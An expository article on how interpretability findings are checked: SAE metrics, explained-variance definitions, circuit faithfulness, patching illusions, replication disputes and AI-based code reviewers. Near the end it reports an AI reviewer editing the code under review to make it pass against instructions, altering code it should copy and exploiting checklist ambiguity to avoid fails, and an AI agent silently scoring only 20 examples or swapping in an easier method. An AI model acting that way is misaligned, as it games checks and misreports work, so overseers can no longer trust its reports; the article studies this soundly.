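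In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a task with known answers, detecting harmful intent in prompts. A linear probe on the model's ordinary activations did this almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts that were not in its training data. Probes that used about 20 SAE latents did well on familiar kinds of prompts but noticeably worse on new ones. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. Without the linear probe for comparison, the SAE results might have looked like a success. After the test, the team made SAE research a lower priority.

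Mueller and colleagues also found that SAE latents were no better than single neurons for locating variables. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the average success rate in Gemma-2 was 77% with a trained rotation, 63% with neurons and 51% with SAE latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also saw poor results from SAE probes on their artificial data, where the features certainly exist, so the results of Mueller and colleagues do not show that real networks lack the features that SAEs are supposed to find.

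In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that interpretability researchers should make more use of proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. Researchers can use a proxy task to find out if they have misunderstood a network.

Proxy tasks are better at testing whether a method is useful than whether its code is correct. ROME's faulty code, for example, passed the obvious practical test. A failure can come from a bug, a weak method or unsuitable training data, and the score alone doesn't show which.

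### Do results on artificial networks carry over?

Researchers who build artificial test cases make modest claims for them. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models "a minimum bar". Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues concede that their networks are very small and do only one task each, so a method that works on them may fail on a language model that does thousands. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso base their data on the assumption that features are directions that add together. If real networks also store information in other ways, an SAE could recover every planted feature and still miss much of what a real network represents.

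These researchers put more weight on failure, arguing that a method that can't find the answer in an easy case is unlikely to find it in a hard one. That is reasonable but not always true. Plain EAP did poorly on InterpBench's networks, which have unusually small gradients, yet came within 0.03 of the full model's behaviour on GPT-2 small and 0.01 on Llama-3.1. Exact patching did worse than random on a known circuit but did best on GPT-2 small. Matching the full model's behaviour doesn't prove that a method found the right circuit, so the poor results on artificial networks may be accurate, but a method can also fail because of some peculiarity of the test network.

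The dispute matters less for finding bugs. A script that starts counting layers from the wrong number will make the same mistake in a compiled model and in GPT-2, however each got its weights. It matters more whether both networks use the same parts of the code. Tracr's models have no layer normalisation, so testing a script on them can't reveal errors in how it handles that step. A test on a network built like GPT-2 would also have missed Marín's probable patching fault in StableLM-2 and the skipped rescaling step in OLMo-2.

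A researcher can plant a known answer in the network under study. For example, they could add a fixed vector to the residual stream after layer 5 whenever the text contains "Mary", then check whether the analysis finds the vector and identifies the right layer. This tests the code on the right architecture, with the rest of the network unchanged. But the researcher chose the vector and its strength, and the network's own features may be much harder to find.

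## Whether interpretability metrics measure what they claim to

Two bug-free scripts can report different values of explained variance for the same sparse autoencoder (SAE), because researchers calculate the metric in more than one way. One script might find every planted answer and report that the SAE explains 89% of the variance in a network's activations, while the other reports 55%.

### Two definitions of explained variance

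Variance measures how widely activations spread around their average. The fraction of variance an SAE explains is 1 minus the ratio of its squared error to the variance. Since activations have many dimensions, a researcher can either sum the squared error and the variance across dimensions before dividing, or divide for each dimension and average the results.

Suppose the activations have only two dimensions. The first has a variance of 100, and the SAE leaves a squared error of 10. The second has a variance of 1, and the SAE leaves a squared error of 0.8.

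pooled = 1 − (10 + 0.8) / (100 + 1) = 89%

averaged by dimension = (90% + 20%) / 2 = 55%

The pooled figure depends almost entirely on the first dimension. The average counts both dimensions equally, so it shows that the SAE mostly fails on the second. Which is better depends on whether small dimensions matter to the network's computation, which can't be determined from either formula.

A third definition divides separately for each activation, then averages the results. If the figures above belonged to two activations instead of two dimensions, the scores would again be 89% and 55%. The choice of definition matters in real models because some tokens have very large activations. In GPT-2 small, the first token has one when the start-of-text token is missing, and in a pooled score it could outweigh all the other tokens in a 128-token text.

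### The k-means comparison

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, mixed two of these definitions in a weekend experiment. SAEs explain most of the variance in activations, and some researchers take this as evidence that activations are sums of a few features. Heimersheim wanted to know whether a method without that assumption could explain as much of the variance.

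The method was k-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. This is similar to an SAE that can use only one latent at a time. On two layers of Pythia-70M, with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, it seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance. Only SAEs with more than 100 active latents matched it.

Josh Engels, a reader, tried to reproduce this and got 60%, but got 72% with Heimersheim's formula. The formula did not subtract the average activation, so it compared the error with the activations' distance from zero instead of their spread. This was an ordinary bug, and fixing it lowered the k-means scores from 80–90% to 72–87%.

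The other problem was a mismatch in definitions, not a bug in either program. Heimersheim pooled the errors for k-means but took the SAE scores from Neuronpedia, which averaged over activations. When both used the same definition, k-means did about as well as basic SAEs and worse than better ones, which often explain over 90%. Heimersheim corrected the post and now considers the result evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

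Heimersheim calls the mismatched definitions the major error and the missing average a minor one. But according to the run logs, the missing average alone accounts for the fall in the k-means scores, so the mismatch must have mattered mainly because it made the SAEs look worse. Within a single layer, the two definitions gave roughly proportional results, so either one, used consistently, will usually rank SAEs in the same order.

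Even the corrected figures are hard to interpret without a negative control. Heimersheim tentatively got 70% to 85% on random data, but had not checked the code and told readers not to trust it. If that range is right, a score of 80% is almost no evidence of sparse features.

### Loss recovered

Explained variance counts every error equally, although some errors make no difference to what the network does. Researchers therefore also look at the network's loss with the SAE's reconstructions in place, often as a fraction:

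loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with SAE) / (ablated loss − normal loss)

The baseline is the ablated loss, measured with the activations removed. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0 and the loss with the SAE is 3.3. If replacing the activations with zeros gives a loss of 10, the SAE recovers (10 − 3.3) / (10 − 3.0), or 96%. If replacing them with their average gives a loss of 5, it recovers (5 − 3.3) / (5 − 3.0), or 85%. The SAE raises the loss by 0.3 in both cases, but it scores higher when the baseline loss is higher.

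The baseline also makes it hard to compare SAEs from different parts of a network. Removing one MLP block might raise the loss only from 3.0 to 3.5, because the residual stream carries everything else past it. An SAE on that block that recovers 96% adds 0.02 to the loss. Removing the whole residual stream might raise the loss to 10. An SAE that recovers 96% would then add 0.28, 14 times as much.

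Reporting the two losses themselves avoids this problem, though few readers know whether an increase from 3.0 to 3.3 is large. Heimersheim likes to express such increases in terms of model size. If an ordinary model with a tenth of the weights also has a loss of 3.3, then swapping in the SAE raises the loss as much as shrinking the model by 90%.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found no two used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure on the published GPT-2 small circuit that handles sentences like the one about Mary and John.

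The circuit's discoverers had reported a faithfulness of 87%, meaning that the circuit's average preference for the right name was 87% of the full model's. They ablated whole components outside the circuit, separately at each word position, by replacing their activations with average ones.

Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they ablated individual connections instead of whole components. The median was well over 100%, even though this version best matches the original claim, which was about connections. Scores were lower when they ablated at every position or replaced components with activations from another sentence. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one. If the circuit's discoverers had started with another procedure, they would have had much less confidence in it or might have chosen a different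 circuit.

The order of averaging matters here too. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 5 points on one sentence and 1 point on another, while the circuit's margins are 4 and 2. Both sets of margins average 3, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 80% and 200%, which average to 140%. In the real data, a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model scored the two names almost equally.

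An average near 100% can also hide large errors that cancel out. Scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit often behaved quite differently from the full model on individual sentences. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

They argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. If a researcher replaces components with zeros, the circuit has to include the parts that make the model produce a name at all. Replacing them with average activations from similar sentences preserves that behavior, so the circuit only has to include the parts that determine which name. Both tasks are reasonable, but they have different answers. This explains why zeros and averages give different results. It doesn't explain why the score also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages,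 since a larger sample doesn't change the task.

Even a compiled model's "correct" circuit can depend on which ablation is used. In the Tracr program that computes the fraction of tokens that are x, the only information the attention head needs from one connection is the tokens' positions. These are the same in every text, so replacing the connection's activation with one from another text changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros breaks the model.

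An earlier study counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, but the three search methods it tested used activations from other texts, and none recovered the full circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score connections and removed the unneeded connections from the answer key. All three methods then recovered the corrected circuit perfectly. A researcher whose method fails a positive control should therefore check that the answer key is based on the same kind of ablation as the method before looking for a bug.

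A standard procedure would make scores comparable without making them valid. Geng and colleagues found that even when two circuits are the same size and come from the same search method, the worse one sometimes scores higher.

### Logit difference or probability

A model's preference for "Mary" over "John" can be measured as the difference between their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. A difference of 3.0 makes "Mary" about 20 times as likely as "John". Researchers can measure a patch's effect on either the logit difference or the probability of the right answer, and the two measures can give quite different results.

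Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers. A patch that raises the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises the probability of "Mary" from 27% to 73%. A patch that raises the logit difference by the same amount, from −4 to −2, raises the probability only from 2% to 12%. The first patch looks more than four times as important when measured by probability.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared probability and logit difference as measures of patching's effect on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Earlier work had suggested that GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact at the last token of the subject. When the researchers corrupted the prompt by swapping in another landmark, patching MLP blocks at that token had 4.33 times as much effect on probability as patching them at the subject's middle tokens. For logit difference, the ratio was 1.22. When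 they used random noise instead, the ratio was 1.74 for probability but 0.77 for logit difference, which means that patching the middle tokens had the larger effect on logit difference.

Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that lower the score of the right name. In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so patching a head could lower it by at most 0.03. The researchers counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so using probability alone would have missed it. The logit difference has no such floor and detected both heads.

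The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise every name's logit equally, since the increases cancel. This is useful for studying how the model chooses between two names, but the measure would not change if a patch made the model predict "the" instead of either name. A researcher can check for this by also measuring how much the patch changes the probabilities of all tokens.

How the prompt is corrupted matters as much as which score is used. When noise was added to the prompt, patching groups of five MLP layers produced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL. When the landmark in the prompt was replaced with another one instead, the peak nearly disappeared. One possible explanation is that noise gives the network inputs unlike those in its training data. On sentences with two names, certain heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After the researchers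 added noise to the repeated name, those heads put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, noise produced a weaker peak than replacement did.

### When a patch works for the wrong reason

Researchers often look for a single direction in a network's activations that represents something, such as which name came first. They can train a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed even if the network does not normally use that direction.

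Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output. The first and third units hold x, and the second is always 0:

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first has no influence on the output, and the second could influence it but never changes.

Suppose the researcher patches from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1, along a direction that combines the first and second units equally. The hidden units start at (1, 0, 1). The first unit differs by 4 between the runs and the second doesn't differ, so the patch adds 2 to each. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The patch leaves the third unit unchanged and uses the difference in the first, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive.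 It still appears to have found where the network stores its input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, where they trained directions to represent the order of two names. One direction was in an MLP block that contributed little to the task, according to earlier researchers, and the other was in the residual stream just after it. In the table, 0% means the patch did not change the model's preference for the right name, and 100% means it removed the preference completely.

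| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| One trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, patching one direction had a large effect, but patching the whole block, including that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. If the block normally carried the name order, patching the whole block should also have worked. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. The researchers also replaced the MLP block's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect, so training a direction can produce this result in a block that has learned nothing.

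An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 units and writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activations don't affect the block's output. This means many directions in the activations could be misleading. Makelov and colleagues argue that this also explains why ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stores the fact.

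Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for disconnected parts also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, everyone accepts the third unit as the right place to patch. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because changes to the second and third units in that ratio cancel in the output. Patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

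The 20% is partly a result of how they calculated it, because removing the disconnected part shortens the direction, which weakens the patch. Rescaling the remainder to a length of 1, as the original code did, restores the full output of 5, although Wu and colleagues expect it to weaken the effect further. But the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because the network has only one output and both remainders point the same way. The test therefore can't tell good directions from bad ones in this network. It can tell them apart in GPT-2's MLP block, which writes to 768 dimensions, so the objection affects the results in the table less.

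Wu and colleagues also note that the 46.7% effect in the MLP block changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they see as a failure to find anything. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers it to 50.25%, the measured effect is about 50%, although almost nothing has changed. But GPT-2 is rarely so close to a tie. On average it preferred the right name by about 3.5 points, or odds of 33 to 1. Reducing this preference by 46.7% leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1, which is a substantial change even though the right name is still more likely.

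The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues also found that the residual stream direction changed about 70% of answers and the MLP direction about 4%. The groups disagree about whether to call the MLP result an illusion, since the direction can affect the output. But the claim that the model stores the name order there is a different one, and the whole-block patch is good evidence against it.

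### A better score with worse latents

A metric can improve while the thing researchers care about gets worse. SAE training usually includes a penalty equal to the sum of the latents' activations, which keeps most of them at zero but also makes strong activations weaker than they should be. In February 2024, Anthropic described an attempt to fix this with a penalty based on tanh, a function that rises steeply near zero and then levels off. Raising an activation from 5 to 10 adds 5 to the usual penalty but almost nothing to the simplest form of the tanh penalty.

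The new SAEs were better on both of the team's standard measures, recovering more of the loss for the same number of active latents, often by a wide margin. A researcher who looked only at these measures would have adopted the change, but the latents were much harder to interpret. Many more of them were active very often, some on over 10% of tokens, and the team could not correct this by adjusting the penalty.

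In August 2024, Anthropic reported that the problem had gone away. SAEs trained with tanh now had about as many frequently active latents as other types, and those latents were about as easy to interpret. The team guessed that other changes to its training method were responsible but did not test this. As with ghost grads, how well the technique seemed to work depended on the rest of the training code. The standard scores were therefore a better guide in August than in February, when they were a poor one, and the team could tell this only by examining the latents.

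### Scoring explanations automatically

Reading thousands of latents by hand is slow, so researchers have language models do it. Anthropic developed two tests in which Claude reads texts on which a latent is active. Neither test needs a written explanation of the latent, whereas OpenAI's score for GPT-2's neurons depends on a written explanation of each neuron.

In the contrastive test, Claude writes two sentences that are as similar as possible except that only one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. The researchers find latents that are active on just one of the sentences. Claude then sees other texts that activate one of these latents and guesses which of the two sentences activated it. In the sort test, Claude sees examples for two latents and guesses which one a new text activates more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on either test.

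Both tests could give a high score to a latent that often fails to activate when it should. Suppose a latent seems to represent dogs but fails to activate on texts about golden retrievers because a more specific latent activates instead. The sort test uses only texts that activate the latent, and the contrastive test leaves out pairs in which neither sentence does, so neither test would count the missed golden retrievers as errors. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem, known as absorption, among the pitfalls of SAE research and recommends measuring how many of the cases that should activate a latent do.

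Anthropic chose which versions of its tests to use by checking whether scores improved as the SAE's loss fell, because it had found in earlier experiments that a lower loss usually meant better latents. This is a sensible way to reject a noisy test, but it also favours tests that agree with the loss when the loss is misleading. A few months earlier, Anthropic had warned that the connection between loss and useful latents was imperfect and might not hold in larger SAEs.

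Later studies found high explanation scores for SAEs on random networks and for SAEs with nearly random decoders, which is another reason for caution. A good score also doesn't show that the network uses the latent. Wu and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's neuron explanations that found that neurons closely associated with a concept can have little or no effect on the model's answers about it.

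### Comparing independent metrics

One way to test a metric is to check whether it agrees with another that could fail for different reasons. In April 2024, Anthropic published reconstruction error and loss recovered for nine SAEs on small models. The two measures rank the SAEs in the same order except for one neighbouring pair. This is some evidence that reconstruction error reflects what affects the network's performance. But both measures come from the same reconstructions, and neither measures whether a person can understand the latents, so they could not have exposed the problem with tanh.

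Agreement between two methods is more convincing when they have less in common. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction for the name order and also calculated one from the weights of the heads that later read the residual stream. The calculation did not use the model's final answers. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. A bug or a lucky training run is unlikely to produce such a close match.

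Disagreement is harder to interpret. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how the same kind of network works. A third study concluded that each was partly right but that their experiments differed too much to compare. When two metrics disagree, researchers have to check that both are meant to measure the same thing before deciding that one is invalid.

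### Planting damage

A valid metric should get worse when a researcher damages the thing it measures. For a circuit, the researcher can randomly delete 5%, 10% and then 20% of the connections and recalculate faithfulness each time. This can expose a problem with scores above 100%. If damage lowers a circuit's score from 120% to 100%, the damaged circuit appears perfectly faithful.

To check explanation scores, the researcher can give each latent another latent's explanation. Scores should fall to about chance. If they stay high, the explanations are probably so vague that they fit almost anything. The researcher can also silence a latent on a random third of the texts that activate it, without changing its explanation. If a test uses only texts where the latent is active, its score will barely change, so it can't be trusted to detect absorption either.

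Anthropic used a milder version of this idea when it compared SAEs at different stages of training, since less training should usually produce worse latents. Deliberate damage gives a clearer result because the researcher knows exactly what got worse.

Anthropic wanted to know whether a small transformer uses the directions that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds. The team switched off one SAE latent at a time, or doubled its activation, and measured how much the transformer's loss rose. Almost any change to a network's activations raises the loss somewhat, so the team compared these increases with the effect of other changes of the same size. Random directions were a weak comparison because many of them hardly affect the network, so the team tried stricter comparisons too. In these preliminary experiments, changing latents generally raised the loss more than the comparison changes did, which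 is evidence that the transformer uses those directions.

### Predicting new interventions

The most demanding test of a metric is whether it predicts the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet. Repeating the same experiment on new examples is not always enough. Makelov and colleagues measured the misleading MLP direction's effect on sentences with new names, objects and wording, and it still reached 46.7%. The explanation failed only in a different kind of experiment, which patched the whole block.

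The invented attention-head script attributes 60% of the model's 3.0-point preference for "Mary" to one head. Suppose disabling only a second head lowers the preference to 2.4 points, which gives that head a score of 20%. If these percentages are shares of the behaviour, disabling both heads should remove 80% of the preference and leave 0.6 points.

The researcher writes down the prediction, 0.6, and runs the experiment. A result close to 0.6 supports treating the scores as shares, at least for these two heads. If the preference falls to −0.9, the heads together explain 130%, probably because each partly makes up for the loss of the other. The code may be correct and both original percentages may be accurate, but the researcher can no longer say that the first head is responsible for 60% of the model's choice.

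## Replication and code review by people and by AI

Researchers often miss their own mistakes because they write their tests with the same assumptions as their code. Another person, who may not share those assumptions, can rerun the original code or write new code from the published description.

### Rerunning and rewriting

Rerunning the code shows whether the files are complete and whether they produce the published number, but it also repeats any bugs. For example, the team that re-examined Hayes and colleagues' study of memorised text reproduced its figures exactly, even though the code left out the start-of-text token.

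Rewriting code from its published description can expose a bug if the description is right and the original code is wrong. For example, someone who had implemented ROME from its published equation would have avoided the wrong-key bug. But if the mistake is in the description, as in Anthropic's earlier instructions for an SAE's starting weights, the new code will contain it too.

A mismatch doesn't show which version is wrong. Suppose a second researcher writes a new script for the attention-head experiment and gets 35% instead of 60%. The original script may have replaced the head's output with zeros although the paper described averages, the new script may have a bug, or the two researchers may have averaged over different sentences. To find the cause, they can first rerun the original code to confirm that it produces 60%, then run both scripts on one sentence and compare the intermediate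 values.

Lan and colleagues use "replication" to mean repeating exactly the same study and "reproduction" to mean repeating it under changed conditions, but many others use the words the other way round. Researchers who claim to have replicated a result should therefore explain what they reran and what they rewrote.

### A dispute about how a small network works

Repeating a study can raise doubts about its conclusion even when the code is correct. In 2023, two groups studied the same kind of small network on the same task and gave different accounts of how it worked.

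A permutation is a way of reordering items. Five cards, for example, have 120 permutations. The network receives two of these and has to find the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network combines two permutations by turning each into a matrix and multiplying the matrices. This would work because mathematicians know how to choose matrices whose product always matches the combined permutation.

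Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded that the network uses a different method. In their account, a neuron tests a simple fact, such as whether card 1 ends up in place 5. If the first shuffle moves card 1 to place 3, card 1 ends up in place 5 only when the second shuffle moves the card in place 3 to place 5.

The neuron can test whether the two shuffles together put card 1 in place 5 by adding two numbers. The first number is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 when the first shuffle puts card 1 in place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 when the second shuffle moves the card in place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to place 5. The sum is zero only if the two places match. Twenty-five such tests, one for each card and place, are enough to identify the combined permutation. The permutations that put a given card in a given place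 form a set called a coset.

Stander and colleagues went through the evidence for matrix multiplication piece by piece.

| Evidence for matrix multiplication | What Stander and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| The network's output scores correlate with a quantity calculated from the matrices | The same correlation, but the coset method also produces it |
| The first and last layers store the matrices | No evidence, except for the simplest case, in which each "matrix" is just 1 or −1 |
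| The middle layer multiplies the matrices | No evidence, with the same exception |
| Removing the parts that the account identifies ruins performance | Similar results, which fit both accounts |

The original figures also provided fairly weak evidence for the multiplication step. In one network trained on permutations of five items, the matrix for the combined permutation explained only 12.44% of the variance in the middle layer.

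Stander and colleagues then tested their own account by interfering with 128 trained networks. If the two numbers have to cancel, reversing the sign of one should make the answer wrong, while reversing both should leave it correct. Accuracy fell to 0% when one sign was reversed and stayed at 100% when both were.

This was weaker support than it seemed. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, performed the same interventions on a network for which the coset account can't be right, and the results went in the same direction. (This is not the Wu who replied to Makelov and colleagues.)

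Wu and colleagues wanted a test that a vague or incomplete explanation would fail. They turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised network's. If the idealised network scores the right answer 5 points above every other answer, and the differences can reduce this lead by at most 3 points, the real network must also be right.

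Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations took an average of 2.20 seconds and showed that the networks were 100% accurate. Using the coset explanation, they could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any network. A check based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for about half of the networks, but 0% for most of the others. When they examined the failures, they found that many of those networks did not fit their explanation.

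A guarantee of 0% doesn't prove that an explanation is false. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the coset account contains correct observations and that their program for it may have been too pessimistic.

Both earlier groups were right about individual neurons, and Wu and colleagues found both patterns in every network they examined. But neither group had fully explained how the neurons work together. In the combined explanation, the matrices move a small set of vectors onto one another, much as rotating a tetrahedron moves its corners, and the network needs a neuron for each pair of vectors. This solved an old puzzle about why networks learn one set of 4 × 4 matrices more often than another. The more common set needs only 5 vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

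Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue for audits of interpretability research, and attribute it to differences in experimental method. But the two teams used the same task and network design, and mostly disagreed about what their measurements meant, so rerunning either team's code would not have settled the dispute. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has since addressed the question mathematically, analysing what networks learn when they combine the elements of any finite group, such as a group of permutations.

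### Testing Anthropic's SAE claims on Llama

Outsiders can't rerun some studies. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had used SAEs to find millions of latents in its Claude 3 Sonnet model, that many were easy to interpret, and that changing a latent could steer what the model wrote. Claude's weights are not public, so Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested the same claims on an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using SAEs that other researchers had published.

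The basic results replicated. One latent in layer 18, which a language model had labelled as mentions of coffee, responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly the more closely a sentence was related to coffee. Llama normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it wrote about coffee when the researchers strengthened the latent.

Other latents did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin", because both words start with the token "coff". When the researchers suppressed this latent and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Another latent, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also responded to exposure in photography.

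In the coffin case, the latent behaved consistently but its label was wrong. Texts about coffee are much more common than texts about coffins, so the sample of texts a model uses to label a latent might include none about coffins. Layer 29 is also near the end of Llama's 32 layers, where a latent may help produce a particular token rather than represent a concept. Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it often had little effect.

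The study used hand-picked examples and lacked the resources to measure how often labels are wrong. Its SAEs had about 32,000 latents per layer, while Anthropic's largest had about 34 million, so a bigger SAE might have separated some of the meanings. The study still shows that a few successful demonstrations are not enough to trust the label on any particular latent, though it can't reveal a bug in Anthropic's code or show that Anthropic's results for Claude are wrong. A researcher can test a label with little effort by trying words that look similar but mean something else.

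### An AI reviewer that runs the code

Careful replication takes time that most reviewers don't have. *The Story is Not the Science* describes MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reviews interpretability research by running its code. Its developers built it on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and tested it on 30 research projects:

- ten attempts by an AI agent to replicate known findings, such as the GPT-2 circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John
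- ten investigations by an AI agent of open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm
- ten collections of code that human researchers had published with their papers

MechEvalAgent first checks whether the conclusions match the recorded results and whether the code follows the plan. It runs the code, then repeats the experiment in a fresh session without access to the original report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. A separate agent compares the new results with the old ones. MechEvalAgent also tests the findings on another model or on new examples. It records each judgement as a pass or fail on a checklist.

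Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a coherence failure, such as a conclusion the results did not support. These rates are misleadingly high because MechEvalAgent reviewed each project three times and counted one failed item in any review as a failure. The items included redundant code as well as wrong results. On average, projects passed at least 75% of the items. The most common coherence failure was a missing measure of uncertainty, which affected all 20 AI-generated projects and four of the ten human ones.

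People and MechEvalAgent reviewed the same projects with the same checklist. People found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more, mostly about reproducibility and whether findings held in new settings. If all of these are real, there were at least 138 problems, of which MechEvalAgent found 118. However, an appendix gives the average number of problems per project that only MechEvalAgent found, and these averages imply a total of about 137, not 51, so at least one of the counts is wrong or measures something else.

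The human judges were three of the paper's five authors. They also rated MechEvalAgent's verdicts, on average above 4.7 out of 5. They had helped build the system and knew what it was supposed to find, so outside judges might have given lower ratings. Only one judge reviewed each project, so there is no way to know how often two judges would have agreed.

The full system agreed with the judges on more than 80% of the checklist items. The researchers also tested a version that could read only the final report and another that could read the code but not run it. These versions averaged about 45% agreement, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin, and both marked too many items as failed. People found the bugs in ROME and the gzip classifier by reading the code, but these AI reviewers needed to run it.

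Rerunning an experiment can expose problems that its report leaves out. An AI research agent looked for the circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete acronyms, such as CEO for "Chief Executive Officer". It reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's output scores and the full model's. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions, used the whole dataset and got 0.72 in all three reviews. The original code had scored only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention and the human judge missed.

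The research agent gained nothing from the shortcut, because the full dataset gave a better score. But a reader would have assumed that 0.66 described the whole dataset, and the first 20 examples may differ from the rest if the file is sorted. Anyone who noticed the number 20 in the code could have found the fault without running anything, but the different result gave MechEvalAgent a reason to look for it.

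The published human code had problems too. One project lacked the code for some experiments in its paper, and another included a notebook that would not open. ROME was one of the ten projects, but the paper on them doesn't mention the wrong-key bug in ROME's code.

People took an average of 2.2 hours to review each project, and 3.35 hours for the human-written code. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for an AI-generated project and about an hour for a human-written one, but it missed 20 problems that people caught. For example, one report gave a neuron's effect as an average across a whole task, when the figure came from only one part of it.

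In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the code it was reviewing to make it pass, although its instructions forbade this. Its developers then restricted its access to files and tracked every change. It also sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy exactly, and tended to use ambiguities in the checklist to avoid giving a fail. Anyone using such a reviewer should run it on a copy of the code and check afterwards that the files are unchanged.

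### Reproducing a claim without its code

AI agents can also rewrite an experiment from scratch. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that proposes explanations of how models work and then tests them. They gave it the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers to measure how reliably it runs experiments. It could not see the papers or their code, so it had to design its own tests. They compared it with Claude Code and with AI Scientist, an earlier system for automated research.

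Three human experts scored how well each system used data, designed the experiment, carried it out and analysed the results. Mechanist scored between 83.3% and 92.2% on these four measures, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code and 31 to 38 above AI Scientist. Two language models also judged the experiments and ranked Mechanist first, though by smaller margins. AI Scientist often used up its budget dealing with missing software and misplaced files, then submitted only a minimal experiment.

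The judges rated the quality of the experiments, and an experiment that contradicted the original paper could still score well if it came with a plausible explanation for the difference. The scores therefore don't mean that about 85% of the claims were true. They are better evidence about the AI systems than about the 16 papers.

Writing new code also forces the researcher to notice what a description leaves unclear. Wang and colleagues' own paper has an example. In one of Mechanist's experiments, a "teacher" model learned to give unsafe laboratory advice. A "student" model then trained only on the teacher's answers that had passed a safety filter, yet its rate of unsafe answers rose from 20.3% to 48.6%. In the main text, both models start from Qwen3.5-9B, and using the same starting model is standard for such experiments. The appendix, however, describes the teacher as a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.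 This may be only a typing error, but someone repeating the experiment would have to ask which model to use.

### When AI writes the code

An AI agent may replace a method with an easier one. For one of the 16 claims, the experiment required recursive feature machines, which find a direction in a model's activations by fitting a predictor repeatedly. Claude Code instead used contrastive activation addition, which subtracts the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another. It also used a fixed steering strength, while Mechanist chose the strength on separate data. Both methods produce a direction for steering the model, so the results would look similar in a chart. If steering failed, a reader might reject the original claim even though nobody had tested it with the right method.

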